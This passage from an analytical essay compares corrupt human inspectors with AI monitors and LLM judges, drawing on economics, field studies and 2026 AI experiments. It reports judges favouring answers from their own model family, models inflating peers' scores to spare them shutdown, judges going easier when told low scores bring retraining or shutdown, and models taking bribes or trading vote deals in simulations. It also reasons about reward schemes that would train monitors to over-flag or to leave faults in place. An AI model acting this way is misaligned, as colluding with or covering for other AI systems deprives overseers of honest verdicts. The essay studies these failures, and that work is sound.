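Familiarity may explain much of this. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment in a text. The judges typically assigned about 50% in answers from their own family, against 25% in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, their estimate of the family effect shrank by 61%. They do not treat this as proof that familiarity is the cause, because predictable text might also be better. But adjusting for human reviewers' verdicts did not reduce the family effect, so quality as the humans judged it did not explain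 the effect.

In 2025 work cited by Awuni and colleagues, Chen and colleagues addressed the question of quality with tasks that had checkable answers. They found that some self-preference was deserved because the judge's own answers were better.

Family bias also affects verdicts on single answers, which are closer to a monitor's work than comparisons are. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to judge whether responses were acceptable. The judges were somewhat less likely to mark a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. This estimate adjusts for how strict each judge was and how often each model gave bad responses.

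### Easier verdicts when a model's future is at stake

A judge might also protect models outside its own family. In the peer-preservation tests, some models raised another model's scores to keep it from being shut down. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) looked for a milder version of this in ordinary safety judging.

Three downloadable models judged the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four prompts. The answers ranged from sound safety advice to openly harmful instructions. One prompt was neutral. Each of the others added a short notice saying that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

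Gupta and colleagues report that the notices lowered the share of "unsafe" verdicts by an average of about three percentage points across two safety benchmarks. The detailed results they list show a smaller average drop of about 1.6 points (2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard). Those results cover 72 combinations of judge, notice, benchmark and type of answer. Verdicts became milder in 46, became stricter in 16 and stayed the same in 10.

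Some of the milder verdicts were improvements, because the judges raised fewer false alarms about safe answers. They were most clearly errors for subtly harmful HarmBench answers, where "unsafe" verdicts fell by about 5.9 points on average. The largest single drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came with the notice about release to millions of users, not with the threat of retraining or shutdown.

One of the judges wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning is not enough to detect the bias. But the search may have been faulty, because the keywords included everyday words such as "consequence" and "production", and it is odd that none of them appeared in so many texts about harmful requests.

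The study also did not include a prompt with an irrelevant notice, so the judges may have responded more to the presence of a notice than to its content.

### What strictness costs

Officers and models both let violations pass, but for different reasons. An officer who fines a neighbour loses goodwill that he may need, and he knows this beforehand. A deployed model loses nothing by rating its own patch harshly or by sending another model for retraining, though it might have learned in training that mild verdicts are well received, as Gupta and colleagues speculate.

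The experiments give some support to this distinction. A judge loyal to particular models would care whose work it was rating, but the author's name barely affected the ratings in Khullar and colleagues' tests. A judge trying to protect other models should also be most lenient when a low score means permanent shutdown. In Gupta and colleagues' detailed results, the threat of shutdown lowered "unsafe" verdicts by about 1.3 points, compared with 2.2 points for retraining and 1.2 points for wide release. These differences could be due to chance, and a lenient verdict also helps a model to win a wide release. Favouritism therefore remains possible, but the results can be explained without it.

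Judges can also be lenient by mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real program that a model judge scored 4 out of 5 and a human expert scored 2. It also describes a judge that was too strict, which failed an agent for not mentioning a stray piece of punctuation even though the agent had found the main fault in a contract.

A principal can make it easier for an officer to be strict by reducing what he loses when he enforces the rules, for example by involving the village in making them. A model has no such loss, so a bonus for strictness or a promise of protection would not address the cause of its leniency. The developer has to change what the model reads before it gives its verdict, or use another model.

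### Judging in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action, and the record of what led to it, into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question in the original conversation, where the system can reuse its earlier processing of the text. A developer who keeps using follow-up questions should at least test the monitor on actions it produced itself.

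The new conversation must also leave out anything else that could influence the judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that an earlier score can remain in the text a judge reads, for instance as a label on a revised draft. For the same reason, Gupta and colleagues propose hiding the consequences of a verdict from the judge.

Comments from other agents can also affect a judge's ratings. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), some judges rated identical answers more leniently after seeing what other agents had contributed, while others rated them more strictly. A developer therefore could not correct for this by adjusting every judge's score by the same amount.

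A fresh context does not remove self-preference, because the text is just as familiar in a new conversation. Awuni and colleagues' judges had taken no part in writing the answers and still favoured answers from their own model family. A judge from a different family avoids that bias, and there is some evidence that outside judges are also more accurate. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents rated themselves and one another. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, peer scores tracked accuracy better than self-scores. But models from different developers can make the same mistakes, so an outside judge may still miss a fault that the first model missed.

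## Monitors that extort, invent offences or need violations to continue

Bribed and lenient monitors let violations pass. A monitor with the power to punish can also make money from people who have broken no rule, and a monitor funded by fines loses its income if everybody complies.

### Charging the innocent

An officer who takes a bribe overlooks a real violation. In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) use "extortion" for a payment that an innocent person makes to avoid a false report, and "framing" for the false report itself.

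Deterrence depends on how much more it costs to break a rule than to obey it. Bribery weakens deterrence by lowering the cost of breaking the rule, and extortion and framing weaken it by raising the cost of obeying. In Polinsky and Shavell's main example, the fine is $10,000 and officers catch 11% of offenders, so an offender's expected loss is $1,100. If officers settle for a bribe of $7,000, the expected loss falls to $770. If officers can also frame 3.3% of the people who obey the rule and demand $7,000 from each, obeying costs $231 on average, and breaking the rule costs only $539 more.

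In the example, each person would gain between $0 and $2,000 by breaking the rule, with every amount equally likely, so these costs determine how many people break it.

| Situation | Average cost of breaking the rule | Average cost of obeying it | Difference | People who gain by breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | $1,100 | $0 | $1,100 | 45% |
| Bribery | $770 | $0 | $770 | 62% |
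| Bribery and extortion | $770 | $231 | $539 | 73% |

Extortion also complicates the case for rewarding monitors who report violations. In Tirole's model, extra pay for evidence was safe because the supervisor could not forge any. But suppose the harbour inspector can invent violations and gets the reward of 5,000 for each one proven. If head office discovers 10% of inventions, takes back the reward and imposes the usual loss of 40,000, each invention earns the inspector an average of 4,500 in rewards and costs an average of 4,000 in losses. The reward that ends bribery therefore makes framing profitable unless head office discovers more than about 11% of inventions.

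Polinsky and Shavell find that the best reward for officers is usually a compromise. The state can set it just low enough that officers do not profit from framing people, but must then tolerate bribery, or just high enough to end bribery, but must then tolerate extortion. They recommend the highest possible fines for bribery and framing but no penalty for extortion. In their model, a penalty for extortion either fails to stop it and raises the amount innocent people pay, or stops it and leads officers to frame them instead, which is worse. They add that this conclusion can change under other assumptions.

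### Tolls on the roads to Aceh

Officers do not always need to accuse anyone to extort money. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, studied truck drivers travelling to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh. Local surveyors rode along on 304 trips between November 2005 and July 2006. The drivers knew who the surveyors were, but the officers apparently noticed nothing unusual, since most trucks carry an assistant.

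The surveyors recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station staff. Bribes, extortion and protection money came to about $40 a trip, or 13% of its cost, which was more than the driver and assistant earned. Drivers interviewed after other trips reported more than twice as much in bribes as the surveyors saw. A driver gets a fixed allowance for the road and keeps what is left, so he has a reason to exaggerate to his boss. There were only 12 interviews, but the gap suggests that studies relying on what people say they paid may be unreliable. The observed trips are also imperfect evidence, since they came from firms that agreed to cooperate.

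At a checkpoint, the driver usually handed over between $0.55 and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes. Surveyors saw 5,387 such payments, and the officer mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of them. A driver who refused risked a beating, a delay, or a ticket for whatever the officer could find. A ticket meant a court appearance and several lost days of work. Payments were about 17% higher when an officer was visibly carrying a gun.

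Weigh station staff engaged in both collusion and extortion. About 84% of trucks were more than 5% over the weight limit, but only 3% of those received a ticket, and the other drivers paid a bribe. The bribe rose by about $0.36 for each extra ton, so a heavier load still cost a little more. But drivers of two-thirds of the trucks that were not overweight at all also paid, which reduced the benefit of staying within the limit.

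During the study, the government was withdrawing more than 31,000 soldiers and police from Aceh under a peace agreement. On one of the two roads, checkpoints inside the province fell from about 30 to two or three. The road continues into North Sumatra, where the number of checkpoints hardly changed and officers raised their prices. For every 1% fall in the number of checkpoints on the whole route, the average payment in North Sumatra rose by 0.5% to 0.8%.

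Olken and Barron explain this by treating the checkpoints as a chain of separate businesses. If the total payment is too high, fewer trucks make the trip and every checkpoint loses money. When some checkpoints close, the trip gets cheaper, and the remaining officers can charge more before drivers give up. Olken and Barron estimate that an 80% cut in checkpoints reduced the total paid at them by only 51%, so higher prices cancelled about 36% of the possible saving. Some of the rise could be due to faster recovery from the 2004 tsunami along one road than the other, but payments also responded to the number of checkpoints when Olken and Barron compared districts crossed on the same trip.

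### Patrols that live on fines

The checkpoint officers could collect from any truck that passed, but a monitor who is paid out of fines needs people to keep breaking the rule. *Efficiency, enforcement and revenue tradeoffs in participatory forest management* (Robinson and Lokina, 2012) describes this problem in 30 Tanzanian villages, where groups of villagers patrol protected forests and fine people who collect wood or other products illegally. The patrollers are officially volunteers, but they kept all the fines in 13 of the 36 arrangements and got nothing in only six. In most of the others, they split the money equally with the village.

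Few villages had recorded many violations. One committee had detected hundreds of cases, but in five years had caught only one person in the act and brought them before the village for punishment. Robinson and Lokina suspect that some patrollers take bribes, though none would admit it. Idle patrols would also leave almost nothing on record.

They therefore built a model in which a patroller decides how hard to patrol, and whether to report the people he catches or take a bribe from them. Villagers can avoid him by walking to a more distant, unprotected forest. The patroller's income depends on how many people he catches, which is easy to count, and not on how much damage he prevents. He earns nothing if he makes no effort, because he catches nobody, or if he patrols so well that everyone goes elsewhere.

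As a simplified example, suppose 200 villagers would collect illegally if nobody patrolled, and each percentage point increase in the chance of getting caught sends four of them to the other forest. At a 25% chance, 100 villagers still come and the patroller catches 25. At 40%, only 40 come and he catches 16, and at 50% nobody comes. A patroller who wants money will go no further than 25%, which leaves half of the illegal collection in place. He only has to limit his patrols, and doesn't need to encourage violations like the South African inspectors who joined in poaching.

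In Robinson and Lokina's main simulation, where a bribe is worth about three-quarters of the fine, a patroller who gets less than about 40% of each fine reports nobody. He works hardest when he keeps the whole fine, but then the village earns nothing. The village's income is highest when his share is between 50% and 90%, depending on how far away the other forest is.

Punishing bribery does not remove the conflict. In *To Bribe or Not to Bribe* (2009), which uses an earlier version of the model, harsher punishment made patrollers report more of the people they caught. But patrollers who received only a small share of the fines also patrolled less, because bribes had been their main reason to go out. The percentages depend on the values chosen for the simulation, and nobody has measured how hard the real patrollers work. Robinson and Lokina suggest selling permits for the least harmful kinds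 of collection, which would bring in money that does not depend on catching anyone.

### Chicago's red-light cameras

Even when cameras do the monitoring, people can profit from how many there are and how they are set. In 2003, Chicago hired Redflex Traffic Systems to install cameras that recorded drivers running red lights, so that the city could ticket them.

Criminal cases have established that Redflex used bribery to get and keep the work. A jury convicted John Bills, a former assistant transportation commissioner, on all counts in January 2016, according to *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Sentenced to Ten Years for Corruption*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois. From about 2003 to 2011, he used his influence to expand the company's business in return for cash, holidays and other benefits. Much of the cash came through his friend Martin O'Malley,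 whom Redflex had hired as a contractor and who earned bonuses as the city added cameras. Redflex's former chief executive, Karen Finley, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bribery and received 30 months in prison, according to the office's *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption*. The indictment alleged about $570,000 in cash and $124 million in contracts, according to the office's summary, *Former Redflex CEO, Liaison, And Chicago Official Indicted For Alleged Corruption*.

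These bribes paid for contracts and cameras. O'Malley's bonuses rose with the number of cameras, regardless of how many drivers ran red lights. The convictions therefore show that people gained from expanding the monitoring, but not that anyone invented violations.

The dispute about invented violations began in July 2014, when the *Chicago Tribune* reported sudden spikes in tickets at a dozen intersections. The newspaper found that city transportation officials had been unaware of the spikes and could not explain them, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Red Light Camera Program Management* (2014). The inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, found likely causes for only three of the spikes, which he blamed on faulty equipment and inaccurate camera settings. He could not explain the rest, partly because records were missing or destroyed, according to ABC7 Chicago's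 *Red light camera management in Chicago 'fundamentally deficient,' IG report says* (2014).

A separate complaint was that, while replacing Redflex with another company, the city began accepting tickets from lights that had stayed yellow for 2.9 seconds instead of the previous minimum of 3. This produced 77,000 extra tickets at $100 each, according to the ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says*. The city agreed to go back to 3 seconds. Ferguson said his office had seen no evidence that the city intended "to do anything nefarious or unfair" (Streetsblog Chicago, 2014). The transportation commissioner argued that the programme's faults had led it to punish too few violations (Chicagoist, 2014).

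Estimates of how many tickets were wrong also differ. Chicagoist's *Audit Upholds Majority Of Red-Light Camera Tickets* (2014) reports that a review ordered by the commissioner found 126 invalid tickets out of 15,885. It also quotes an administrative judge who said he had thrown out 60 to 70% of the tickets that drivers contested before him, and had seen evidence of short yellow lights. Both figures could be accurate, because drivers are more likely to contest a ticket that looks wrong.

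A difference of a tenth of a second in the length of the yellow lights was worth up to $7.7 million in fines, although drivers had not changed their behaviour. The evidence does not establish that anyone shortened the lights for money, but whoever sets an automated monitor's threshold can create offences on that scale without faking any photographs.

### What a reward for each flag would teach

A company that charged customers for each suspected violation its AI monitor flagged could earn more by lowering the monitor's threshold for flagging. Similarly, if a developer rewarded the model during training for every flag, whether or not it was correct, training would favour flagging everything.

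A penalty for false flags helps only if it is large enough. Suppose a correct flag earns 10 points, a false one loses 1, and passing the work earns nothing. Flagging then scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of a fault is above one in eleven, about 9%. In the ten-round reviewing game, 13% of the work was wrong, so with these rewards a reviewer could flag every piece without reading it and earn an average of 0.43 points per piece.

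If 95% of the work were correct, flagging everything would lose 0.45 points per piece, so flagging work unread becomes less attractive as agents improve. When a reviewer earns points for correct verdicts, better agents instead make it more attractive to approve work unread.

Better agents also leave an honest monitor with less to find. A monitor that flagged every fault and nothing else would earn 1.3 points per piece when 13% of the work is wrong, but only 0.5 when 5% is. It is then in a similar position to the forest patroller. If the monitor also gives the agents feedback, and training rewards its total points over many rounds, it could earn more from vague comments that leave the faults in place than from advice that helps the agents fix them. A developer could avoid this by rewarding each verdict separately, so that the monitor gains nothing by leaving faults for later rounds.

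These are calculations about what training would favour, and none of the experiments on AI reviewers described so far rewarded the reviewer for each flag. Shao and colleagues' proof graders come closest, but inventing a flaw did not increase their reward, whereas it would if each flag were rewarded. The developer could require proof of each fault, but the monitor might then learn to write convincing false accusations, as the models in Zhou's experiments learned to write convincing wrong answers.

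### Models in government roles

Extortion requires authority over others, which most AI monitors have only in a narrow sense. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave language models much broader powers in a simulation published in March. Each agent played an institution, such as a treasury, a court or a parliament. Another model acted as game master, passing on messages and deciding the result of each action.

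The agents worked under three invented systems of government. The "communist" one concentrated power in a central executive, the "socialist" one had an elected parliament and a planning commission, and the "federal" one separated the branches of government. Gemini 3 Flash checked 28,112 segments of the transcripts for 14 kinds of misconduct, including bribery, extortion and selective enforcement. A run counted as corrupt if at least one segment met the threshold. The table gives the share of runs with what Vedanta and Kumaraguru call core corruption, which covers direct abuse of authority and exchanges of favours or money.

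| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of authority mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model failed almost everywhere. The results for GPT-5 mini and Claude partly support this, since both did best under the socialist system and much worse under at least one of the others. But each did worst under a different system. Under the communist system, results ranged from 10% to 90% across models, even excluding the two largest Qwen models. That gap is wider than the gap between systems for any single model.

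Each percentage also comes from only eight to twelve runs. Claude's 60% under the federal system is six runs out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 88%. The federal system had 28 agents and the communist one 21, so differences in transcript length may have given some runs more chances to fail. The systems are simplified scripts, so the results are weak evidence about real governments. Vedanta and Kumaraguru saw a similar pattern when they removed the political labels, but they tried this with only one model. They also report, without figures, that light safeguards reduced the risk in some settings.

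Human reviewers checked the judge, itself an AI monitor, on 200 segments. They disagreed with 18% of its accusations, and it missed 26% of the segments they considered corrupt. The 18% figure directly measures over-flagging in a monitor that earned nothing for its flags, and whose misses outnumbered its false accusations. But one segment could condemn a whole run, so even occasional false accusations could raise the percentages in the table.

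The results combine extortion with other forms of corruption and do not separate the agents by role, so they cannot show whether an agent with the power to punish used it to demand something from the agents it oversaw. None of the other experiments described so far tested this, or tested whether an AI monitor would keep violations going because it gained from them. The nearest case is Meta's higher rates for suspected scam advertisers, but there the gain goes to a company and the motive is disputed.

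An AI monitor would need to be able to make threats and gain from being paid before it could extort anyone. The classifier in Claude Code can block a command but would gain nothing from a payment. Vedanta and Kumaraguru's basic set-up let agents send private messages and transfer money, which makes extortion at least possible. An AI monitor with similar powers over other agents would be a better test of extortion than either system.

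## Superiors who share in the gain

Officers who take bribes or extort money usually have superiors who could stop them, but some superiors take a share instead. In the canal systems of southern India, engineers passed part of their illegal income to senior officials and politicians, who decided which engineers got the best posts.

### The market for canal posts in southern India

*How to Make 'Street Level' Bureaucracies Work Better*, by the political economist Robert Wade, draws on fieldwork he did in Andhra Pradesh between 1975 and 1982. The state's irrigation department had about 40,000 employees in a single hierarchy. At the bottom, patrollers watched the channels and opened and closed the gates. The engineers above them divided the water between larger areas and supervised maintenance.

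The engineers had two sources of illegal money. Contractors gave them a share of what the department paid for construction and repairs, and farmers paid them for water. Farmers would often have paid much more for canal water than they were charged, which left room for a bribe. An engineer could cut off water to a vulnerable area, threaten to do so, or start a rumour that water was short. Farmers came to treat an official warning of a shortage as a signal to offer bribes. Engineers therefore gained from keeping farmers uncertain, and Wade thought this made them likely to oppose any reform that weakened their control of the water.

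These bribes occasionally did some good. Villages at the far end of a canal run short first, and some got water only because they had paid the staff to patrol the gates upstream. Wade's impression was that this happened too rarely to make up for the uncertainty.

Estimates of the money officials made from contracts vary widely. Wade cites a study by Pant of a canal system in Bihar, India, where contractors normally gave about 30% of the bill to supervisors and their superiors and 10% to office staff. After the contractor's profit, only 40 to 50% was left for the work. In the early 1960s, witnesses told a government committee that payments of 7 to 11% were usual in public works. Transparency International (2008), an anti-corruption organisation, put the extra cost of irrigation contracts in India at 25% or more. The estimates come from different places and decades, so they are better evidence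 that contractors regularly paid officials than of how much they paid.

Engineers also had to pay for their posts. *Institutionalised corruption in Indonesian irrigation* (Suhardiman and Mollinga, 2016) summarises Wade's findings. The rules required officials to change posts within three years, and those who wanted a good post had to buy it at a price that reflected the illegal income it was expected to bring. Senior bureaucrats controlled the transfers of lower officials and the minister controlled those of higher ones, often with state assembly members involved. Officials had no right to state a preference, receive a reason or appeal.

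Suppose a post costs 60,000 rupees to buy and brings in 100,000 in bribes. An engineer who buys it and collects the bribes makes 40,000, while one who refuses them loses 60,000. Anyone who buys such a post therefore starts with a debt that is hard to repay from a salary alone.

The politicians needed the money for elections. According to Wade, it was not worth running for the state assembly without at least 100,000 rupees. Even a serious candidate for village head in 1981 could expect to spend 30,000 to 50,000 if the seat was contested. Candidates commonly bought votes, and ministers might have to pay the state's chief minister for the department they wanted.

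Politicians could also transfer away an engineer who did not pay enough or who refused favours to their supporters, especially contractors. In the bribe condition, head office dismisses any inspector it catches taking bribes, so the risk of losing a valuable job keeps inspectors honest. Here, superiors could remove an engineer from his post for failing to pass bribes on. By this reasoning, a better-paid post would have given an engineer more to lose by staying honest, and his superiors could have charged more for it.

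Mollinga's own fieldwork in the same region, which began in 1991, suggests that officials came to earn less from water and relatively more from construction, perhaps because the department had lost staff and authority on the large canals. The payments still seem to have been organised in the same way.

### Upeti in Indonesia's irrigation agency

Officials in Indonesia's irrigation agency call their payments to superiors *upeti*, an old word for the tribute that followers gave a king. Suhardiman carried out 100 interviews about the agency between September 2003 and February 2005, 61 of them with its officials. All of these officials confirmed that they had handed out upeti or benefited from it. Suhardiman and Mollinga describe the rules of the system but leave out individual cases to protect the interviewees.

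The money came from construction projects, many of them funded by foreign donors. Each project had a head who controlled its budget. High officials chose project heads largely for the payments they expected to receive from them, and other officials called project heads "ATMs". The table shows the usual division of a budget of 100.

| Recipient | Share | Amount | Left in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
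| Project head | 10% of the total | 10 | 90 |
| High officials in the ministry | 20% of the total | 20 | 70 |
| Head of the provincial agency and close aides | 15% of what is left | 10.5 | 59.5 |
| Officials of the district agency | 10% of what is left | 5.95 | 53.55 |

The contractor received the remaining 54 or so. Officials at different levels gave matching figures, but the shares varied. A project head who ignored inflated prices in the contractor's proposal might get the contractor to pass 20% to the high officials, while a strict one might get the contractor to pass only 10%. The provincial share could also be as low as 10%.

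The agency kept one set of books for the official budget and another for the payments. Local officials showed Suhardiman the second set. The ministry's inspector general was among the high officials who received a share. Project heads also negotiated with the two state audit agencies over how much the auditors would get, so another layer of auditors could have meant one more group to pay.

Some of the money went to ordinary staff. Project heads set aside a reserve that paid for medical treatment, children's higher education and weddings, but an official who broke the agency's unwritten rules could not draw on it. Staff said that anyone who refused to take part could not be promoted. An honest engineer in Indonesia could lose help with hospital bills, as well as the bribes and colleagues' trust that an honest inspector on the South African coast gave up.

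Orders from the top had little effect. In November 2003, the minister of public works told newly appointed senior officials that upeti "should be forbidden". A mid-career official told Suhardiman that no minister could stop the payments while promotion depended on them. The government had abolished the ministry in 1999, after an anti-corruption movement, but its officials regained their power within a few years.

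### Too little supervision, or nobody to supervise

Such systems have two competing explanations. The first, principal-agent theory, treats bribery as a failure of supervision. In this theory, the superior wants the rule kept, while the subordinate has other interests and knows more about what happens at the canal. The bribe condition is one version of this theory. The theory's remedies are better pay, more checks and heavier punishment, and it predicts that a superior who gets these tools will use them against bribery.

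A World Bank review of Indian irrigation contrasted the staff's modest salaries and weak incentives with what they could gain from colluding with contractors or charging farmers for favours. India's water minister confirmed that the review had made this comparison, according to a record from the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 1991).

Persson, Rothstein and Teorell (2013), in *Why Anticorruption Reforms Fail*, reject this explanation for countries where corruption is widespread. From interviews in Kenya and Uganda, they conclude that corruption there is closer to a collective action problem, in which everyone might prefer honest government but nobody gains by being honest alone. Reforms based on that explanation assume that an incorruptible principal exists, and Persson and colleagues argue that these reforms break down when there is none.

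If they are right, higher pay and tougher inspections will fail when the people who apply them also profit from the bribes. An inspector with new powers, for example, can demand a larger share. Each official has reason to wait for the others to change first, so reform would have to change what many officials expect of one another at about the same time.

Suhardiman and Mollinga's evidence supports part of this. In the Indonesian agency, superiors and subordinates wanted the same thing and both understood the second set of books, whereas in the first theory they want different things and hide information from each other. But Suhardiman and Mollinga question whether officials were calculating their gains, since quite a few felt obliged to take part out of loyalty to colleagues and patrons. If so, even a credible promise that everyone else would stop might not be enough to make them stop.

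The pay experiments do not settle the dispute. Both theories would have predicted little effect from doubling police pay in Ghana, because nobody increased the checks. In Punjab, bonuses for tax officials raised revenue even though many inspectors in the department took bribes. That is hard to explain if reforms of this kind always fail where corruption is common. The provincial government wanted the revenue and could count it at the bank. The first theory's remedies can apparently work when somebody above the corrupt officials wants the rule kept and can measure the result without relying on those officials.

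Defenders of the first theory could say that a corrupt minister is just another agent, whom voters need to supervise. But in Andhra Pradesh, politicians bought some of the votes with the engineers' money. The weakness of the collective action theory is that its supporters can explain any failed reform by saying that too few people changed, which makes the theory hard to prove wrong.

Wade also criticised the first theory, which he thought overlooked superiors who cheat their subordinates. He compared the Indian canals with those in South Korea, where he did fieldwork in 1979. In India, information travelled up the hierarchy, and staff at each level could control what those above them heard. In Korea, every employee of a canal organisation who was not a patroller also supervised one patroller. Once or twice a week, the supervisor visited the patroller's area unannounced and often talked to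 farmers on the way. These visits were expensive, but they brought information to every level directly, so no single superior could easily suppress it.

The Korean organisations also got most of their operating budget from farmers' water payments, which gave staff a reason to care whether the water arrived. Wade's *Trust as a Factor in Canal Performance* recommends changes of this sort, including a different source of operating funds and a different relationship between operation and construction. But Wade did not claim that the Korean system would work the same way in India. Korean staff knew one another for most of their careers, which could have made collusion easier, and he points to frequent outside inspections, an authoritarian government and the threat from North Korea as possible reasons it did not.

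He also warned against simply excluding politicians from irrigation, because in many cases farmers would then face worse extortion from the engineers. Politicians took a share of the money, but farmers could at least appeal to them.

Davis (2004) provides some evidence of what changes when corruption falls. The study of water and sanitation agencies in South Asia used interviews and group discussions with more than 1,400 staff, customers and other informants. Where corruption had fallen, staff had become answerable to different people, and misconduct at work had become harder to justify morally. The first change fits the supervision theory. The second fits the collective action theory better, because colleagues' disapproval makes it harder for an official to justify a bribe. The two changes occurred together, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed.

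### Firms that run their own monitors

When a company uses an AI monitor to check its own product, the monitor's superior is the company itself, which can also gain from violations. The company receives the income directly, so no money has to be passed up to it. It also sets the monitor's threshold, the estimated probability of a violation at which the monitor blocks an action.

Suppose the monitor estimates that an action is a violation with probability p. The company loses c when a harmless action is blocked, through lost sales, delays or annoyed users, and m when a violation gets through. Blocking is better for the company when pm > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(c + m). Say c is 10 and a violation does 90 in total harm. If the company bears all of that harm, its best threshold for blocking is 10%. If it bears only a tenth, m is 9 and the threshold rises to about 53%. When p is between these thresholds,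 the company gains by approving actions that do more harm than good on average, even if the monitor estimates every probability honestly.

According to Meta's documents, the company banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Under this formula, that threshold is the best choice if banning an honest advertiser costs the company 19 times as much as keeping a fraudulent one. Meta also charged suspected scammers higher rates, which it described as a deterrent. Those rates would have lowered the cost of keeping them, or even made keeping them profitable. The formula cannot show how Meta chose the threshold, and a cautious company might also set a high one out of fairness, because a ban can ruin an honest business.

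Anthropic's incentive is different with the classifier in Claude Code. If the classifier misses a command that deletes a user's files, the mistake harms a customer, who may cancel a subscription. Anthropic therefore bears more of the cost of that mistake than Meta bears when a scammer defrauds one of its users. Anthropic also has a reason to avoid false alarms, because they slow the agent down and interrupt the user. The greater risk may be harm to outsiders, such as a company whose systems the agent breaks into, because they have no subscription to cancel.

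Competition could create a collective action problem among companies. If customers prefer the agent that interrupts them least, a company that sets a strict threshold loses business to more lenient competitors, even if all of them would rather be strict. This is an inference from the incentives, and none of the cases described here shows a company loosening a monitor because a competitor did.

Companies also rely on employees to report weaknesses in their monitoring, and those employees answer to the same management. An employee who takes a safety concern to an outside evaluator may have to share sensitive information to explain it. If the company then dismisses the employee for breaking its rules on such information, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the breach was the real reason or a pretext. Either way, other employees may become more careful about talking to outsiders, just as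 South African inspectors kept quiet after seeing what happened to colleagues who complained.

### Paid managers in a game between models

Researchers have also tested whether models trade favours for a position of authority. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play a game in which each model received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. A model got back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributed, so it earned most by contributing nothing, although the group earned most if everyone contributed everything.

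One player was the manager, who saw what each of the others contributed and could punish or reward them. Each token the manager spent from their own earnings took three tokens from another player or gave that player three. The group elected a manager every five rounds, and candidates could send private messages to voters. In one experiment, the manager also received a salary of five tokens per round.

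Seyedin and colleagues write that five of the six models began trading private favours once the job was paid. Their figures, given here as deal offers per 100 turns (a turn is one round for one player), show a narrower result.

| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
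| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Five models made deals when the manager had a salary, but Claude and Qwen also made them without one, so only three began making deals when the salary was added. Each condition had five games of 20 rounds, so Grok's rate comes to about seven messages. The study does not report how much results varied between games, so the increases for Grok and Claude could be due to chance. The larger changes for Qwen and Gemini are better evidence that the salary mattered. Offers also became less common when the manager had to pay three tokens per round for the job.

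What counted as a deal is also uncertain. Seyedin and colleagues define a deal offer as a promise of a reward in exchange for a vote, but in one of their examples, Qwen suggests that both players contribute ten tokens. In another, Claude promises to reward cooperation and asks for the recipient's vote, which could be an ordinary election promise. A language model sorted many of the messages, and no human reviewers checked its categories. Of the deals the researchers could follow to the end, only 18% went through, while voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%.

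Even taken at face value, these deals differ from those in Andhra Pradesh, where officials bought posts from their superiors. Candidates in the game sought votes from the players they would supervise, and nobody ranked above the manager to demand a share. The players could in principle vote out a bad manager, but challengers split the opposing votes. Groups made up of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only four of 48.

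The results from groups without a manager are the most relevant to the collective action theory. Qwen contributed nothing when it played only with copies of itself, but in a group with four copies of Claude, 99.5% of all turns included a contribution. In mixed groups with Qwen and Grok, the two models that cooperated least on their own, both drifted towards contributing nothing by the final round. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can restrain one uncooperative member but not two.

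Their detailed figures do not fully support this rule. In the mixed group without Grok, Qwen was the only one of the two present, yet the share of turns with a contribution was 13.5 percentage points lower than when the same group had an elected manager. Qwen's behaviour may have depended as much on which models surrounded it as on how many of them cooperated. Each of these groups played only two games, and all six models are older than today's strongest models.

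## Rotation and random assignment

No court will enforce a bribe, so a skipper who bribes an inspector has to trust him, and the inspector has to trust the skipper. That trust usually takes repeated meetings to build. Rotation moves monitors to new posts before it can form. Random assignment chooses the monitor for each case by chance.

An inspector who will soon move on has less reason to return a favour, since he will not be there to receive the next one. The skipper can work this out, so he will expect less in return for a gift of fish. He also does not know how the next inspector will react to a gift.

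### A bribery game with changing partners

In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation in offices at risk of corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, pointed out that nobody had clear evidence this would work. Bribery had influenced the choice of Olympic host cities even though a city and a committee member deal with each other only once, and people in laboratory games often reward a stranger's trust.

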